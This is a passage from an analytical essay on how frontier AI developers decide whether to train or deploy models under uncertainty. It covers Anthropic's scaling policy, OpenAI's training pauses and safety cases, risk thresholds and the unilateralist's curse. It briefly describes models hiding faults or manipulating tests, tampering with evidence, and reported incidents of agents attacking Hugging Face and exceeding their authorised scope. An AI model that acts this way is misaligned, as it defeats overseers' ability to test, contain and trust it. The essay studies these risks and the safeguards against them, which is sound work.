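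Critics objected that an action that suits one scenario can be harmful in another. If alignment is easy, training larger models quickly brings benefits sooner and does little harm. If alignment is nearly impossible, or if deception appears suddenly as models grow, the same training could be disastrous. The critics also worried that a company that takes every scenario seriously can always defend scaling by pointing to one in which scaling is fine. Some critics thought that because Anthropic expected larger models to surprise it, it should stop and study the existing ones.

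Anthropic argued in its defence that the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, so researchers need such systems to study them. Some safety methods also work only on large models. An Anthropic researcher added that somebody has to develop the simple techniques before anyone can examine how they fail.

The portfolio argument is convincing for research budgets because a company can fund several kinds of research at once, and a project suited to the wrong scenario usually wastes only money. But a company cannot hedge this way when it decides whether to train a larger model. If the pessimistic scenario is true, a good research portfolio helps only if it reveals the danger in time and the company then stops. Anthropic's defence of scaling therefore depends heavily on when it would stop.

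### Anthropic's changed commitment to pause

Anthropic first set out how it would make these decisions in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company had to show that continuing was safe, and it could end a pause by building the safeguards.

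The company replaced that commitment in February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it explains that the overall risk depends on many developers. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone. It promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

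- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

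For now, a model counts as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

This can be read as reversing the burden of proof for a binding pause. Under the original policy, Anthropic had to pause if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Under the new one, it has to pause only if there is good evidence about its competitors, so uncertainty now favours continuing. If a competitor is close behind and careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay, even if it has learned nothing reassuring about its own model.

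The company must still give its reasons for continuing in a Risk Report, published every three to six months, that explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must also approve. Weighing benefits against risks resembles maximising expected utility, but that too is an interpretation, since the policy does not specify how much benefit would justify a given risk.

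Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and some decided that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but outsiders cannot rely on this freedom as they could on a promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

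In Version 3.0, Anthropic also recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Once AI systems can automate research, it wants developers to consider that a model may have tampered with much of the key evidence.

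### How Anthropic reaches a verdict of low risk

Anthropic's assessments of particular models show what it accepts as evidence. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 starts with Anthropic's prior expectations, which draw on experience with earlier models, what the training rewarded, and how hard it is to produce a model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. It then covers the results of alignment tests, and finally whether the model could have undermined those tests. This order suits a developer that reasons by Bayes' rule.

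A later assessment, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, compared the model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. It found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. This approach in effect puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the new model is worse. The comparison is useful if Fable 5 really was safe, but if both models had the same hidden fault and concealed it during tests, Opus 5 would still compare well.

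*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar complaint about an earlier model. It praises Anthropic's openness about the limits of its methods, but finds that some reassuring conclusions rest on comparisons or tests that Anthropic's own findings call into doubt. The criticism shows only that some of the verdicts are too confident, not that the model is unsafe.

"Very low" is also hard to use in a decision. In the running example, a developer should deploy fully only if the probability of misalignment is below about 4.4%. A reader cannot tell whether a "very low" risk is below that figure, or whether the description already includes the possible damage.

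Incidents can reduce a developer's confidence in such a verdict. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. This is a sensible response to surprising evidence, but it also means that the earlier verdicts were not seriously tested until something went wrong.

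### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

OpenAI became more cautious after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. In September, it paused training of its latest models after further incidents. The Associated Press reported that it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

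In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

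The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers who want to continue training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further training. A monitor would alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before a misaligned action led to harm. The guidelines do not cover deployment, so a developer could follow them completely and still have no agreed standard for release.

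In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It now requires a safety review and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Presumably it would release a withheld model once reviewers found that the model met the standards. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

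During training, OpenAI does not fully rely on a model being aligned. It trains frontier models without live internet access, confines them to isolated computers, and has its strongest models try to break out. Planning for possible misalignment is a working belief that OpenAI adopts for training, whatever its staff privately think of the model. The difficult step comes later, when the company gives the model more access and has to rely more on its alignment, just as a mistake would do more harm.

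In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* linked resuming frontier training to stronger defences. OpenAI may have resumed training mainly because it had reduced the harm a misaligned model could do, and less because it had become more confident that its models were aligned. That can be reasonable. In the running example, if better containment reduced the loss from full deployment to 200 from 900, the credence required for full deployment would fall from about 0.956 to 0.8. The pause also fits option value reasoning, because OpenAI used the time to improve its defences and look for weaknesses in them.

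### Do developers have explicit criteria?

Other industries state how much risk they accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

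AI developers more often use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues call these a poor substitute for a measure of risk because they show that harm is possible but not how likely it is. In the running example, a capability threshold gives some information about the size of the loss, 900, but none about the credence in alignment, p. A developer needs both to choose between full and restricted deployment.

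Developers also use marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as a competitor's model or the company's previous one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can let total risk rise unnoticed. Suppose the first model in a series carries a 1% risk, and the company approves any model that adds no more than one percentage point to its predecessor's risk. After ten more releases the risk could be 11%, even though every model met the standard.

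Ziosi and colleagues also find that companies usually assess one kind of risk at a time, and often have no stated method for deciding whether all the risks together are acceptable. Some companies mention weighing costs against benefits, but cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is great and harms are hard to quantify. Planners for climate change and natural disasters sometimes use Robust Decision Making, which tests each option against many possible futures, but whether it suits frontier AI is largely unknown. They therefore list the choice of a decision method under high uncertainty as an open problem. This evidence does not show that AI companies in general follow Hurwicz's criterion, maximin or any other formal rule.

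A safety case can set out the evidence for a claim, but someone still has to decide what risk is acceptable and how strong the argument must be. Ziosi and colleagues write that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety when failures are unpredictable.

The people who approve a release may also not understand the safety argument they are given. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, cite pressure to decide quickly and the growing use of AI to write the documents. They propose that each decision-maker write a statement showing that she can explain, challenge and revise the argument, and listing what she does not understand and whether it matters. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and found that it led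 them to improve both the system and the argument. They have not yet tested whether it reveals how well a real decision-maker understands a case.

Such a statement could also record an optimism weight. An executive who approves full deployment in the running example must have either a credence or an optimism weight above about 0.956. If she had to write down which of the two it was, and why, others could at least challenge it.

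### Taking risks for other people

At both companies, insiders make the final decision, while most of the people who could suffer from a mistake have no say. In *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that when we take risks for someone whose attitude to risk we do not know, we should choose as though he had the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. If we do know his attitude, we should use that.

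The rule is plausible in everyday cases. Suppose a friend leaves you her savings to invest and you cannot reach her. Even if you and most of your acquaintances love risky investments, you would probably choose something safe. If you gambled and lost, she could fairly complain that she would never have agreed to it.

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak developed a theory that lets a rational person give extra weight to bad outcomes even when she knows the probabilities. For an act with two possible outcomes, its value is:

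worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p².

With that attitude, a developer with a credence of 0.6 in alignment values restricted deployment at −40 + 0.36 × 100 = −4 and holds back, although restricted deployment has an expected utility of 20. A developer with a credence of 0.97 restricts deployment instead of deploying fully. The required credence rises from 0.4 to about 0.63 for restricted deployment and from about 0.956 to about 0.978 for full deployment.

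For both kinds of deployment, r(p) is the weight on the best outcome, just as α is in Hurwicz's rule. This suggests extending Buchak's rule to a developer that has no credence. The developer should use the lowest optimism weight that a reasonable person exposed to the risk might have, rather than the weight its founders would choose for themselves. If reasonable weights run from 0.5 to 0.97, the developer should use 0.5 and restrict deployment.

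One difficulty with the extension is that someone has to decide which attitudes are reasonable, and if complete pessimism is among them, the rule becomes maximin. Another is that delay can also cause deaths, so it is not always clear which choice is more cautious. Like the people a misaligned model might harm, patients who need a new drug did not choose their position.

Many decisions impose the same risk on everyone, although people disagree about how much risk to take. If the most cautious person always decides, one person can block something that almost everyone wants, but if the average person decides, many people face a risk they would have refused.

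A public authority could make this choice with more legitimacy than a company, because it does not profit from the release and the public has some power to replace it. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation a government agency, not the airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. An authority can still choose badly, and a vote in one country does not give the consent of people elsewhere.

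### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning developers may take too much risk as a group, because one developer's judgement can have consequences for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

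The same thing can happen to AI developers if any one of them can release a dangerous kind of system. Suppose five developers assess such a system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%. This can happen even if none of them is reckless, because the outcome depends on whichever developer makes the most optimistic mistake.

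| Number of developers | Chance of a release if any one can decide | Chance of a release if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.1% |

The figures assume that developers make mistakes independently. Real developers hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar tests, so their mistakes probably overlap. This overlap lowers the chance that at least one of them will make a mistake, but it also weakens the protection of a majority vote. If a misaligned model can pass a test that all five developers use, all five may approve it.

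The curse also affects credences. Suppose five developers examine the same model, and their credences that it is aligned are 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.94 and 0.97. Only the last would deploy it fully. But the average credence is 0.892, and at that level the expected utility is −8 for full deployment and about 49 for restricted deployment. If all five are equally competent, the most optimistic developer should suspect that its estimate is too high because none of the others share it.

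Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg conclude that people in this position should be less ready to act alone. They can share their evidence and decide together, or follow what a majority would choose. If they cannot communicate, each can demand stronger evidence than they would if they were the only one deciding. In the example with five developers, each would have to lower their chance of a mistake from 10% to about 2% to bring the chance that at least one of them makes a mistake down to 10%.

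A similar problem arises when any one party can prevent something good. If five regulators must all approve a safe release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 41%. The curse is therefore a reason not to let a single outlier decide, and it supports caution only where one outlier can release the system.

### Does caution only cede ground to others?

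The most common argument against restraint is that if a careful developer slows down, careless ones will take the lead. They will release similar systems anyway, with weaker safeguards, and the careful developer will lose influence over laws and industry standards. It may also lack the advanced systems it would need to study alignment or to defend against other companies' misaligned AI.

Anthropic has weighed such considerations since its early days. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic says it began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. By then, a release pushed competitors forward less than an earlier one might have.

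The argument's force depends on how much a risky release would change what competitors do. Suppose a developer has a credence of 0.8 that its model is aligned, so full deployment has an expected utility of −100 and restricted deployment 40. A competitor may release a worse system, with an expected utility of −200. If the competitor will release it regardless, both options get worse by the same amount, and the developer should still choose restricted deployment. Full deployment is better only if it lowers the chance of the competitor's release by more than 70 percentage points, because the gap between the two options is 140 and 140/200 = 0.7. In practice, full deployment may well make competitors hurry.

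A developer may also want to stay ahead so that it can use its position well. Suppose this benefit adds 50 to the value of fully deploying an aligned model. The credence required for full deployment falls from about 0.956 to 860/950, or about 0.905. A misaligned model brings no such benefit, because it cannot be trusted to help with safety research or to defend against other systems. The argument for staying ahead is therefore weakest when a developer is least sure of its own model. A restricted release, or keeping the model for internal research, might also preserve much of the lead.

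Every developer can make the same argument about the others. If five companies all want to slow down but each expects the rest to continue, all five will continue and cite the others as the reason. Companies are also likely to overestimate how much safer they are than their competitors. An outsider who hears all five make the argument knows that at most one of them can be the most careful.

Conditional promises are a better response than slowing down alone or racing. A company can promise to delay if its competitors do, which protects it from falling behind and gives them a reason to join. Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors when all of them have strong safety measures is partly a conditional promise. But the commitment depends on strong evidence about what happens inside other companies, and each company has reasons to keep that information secret. Competition law may also limit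 what companies can agree to.

Outside reviewers could supply some of the evidence. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic must have at least one external reviewer examine a Risk Report on a highly capable model if the company withholds important information in the report from the public. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and publishes its own conclusions. If several developers accepted such reviews, each would have better reason to believe that the others were being careful, and less excuse to continue if the others were.
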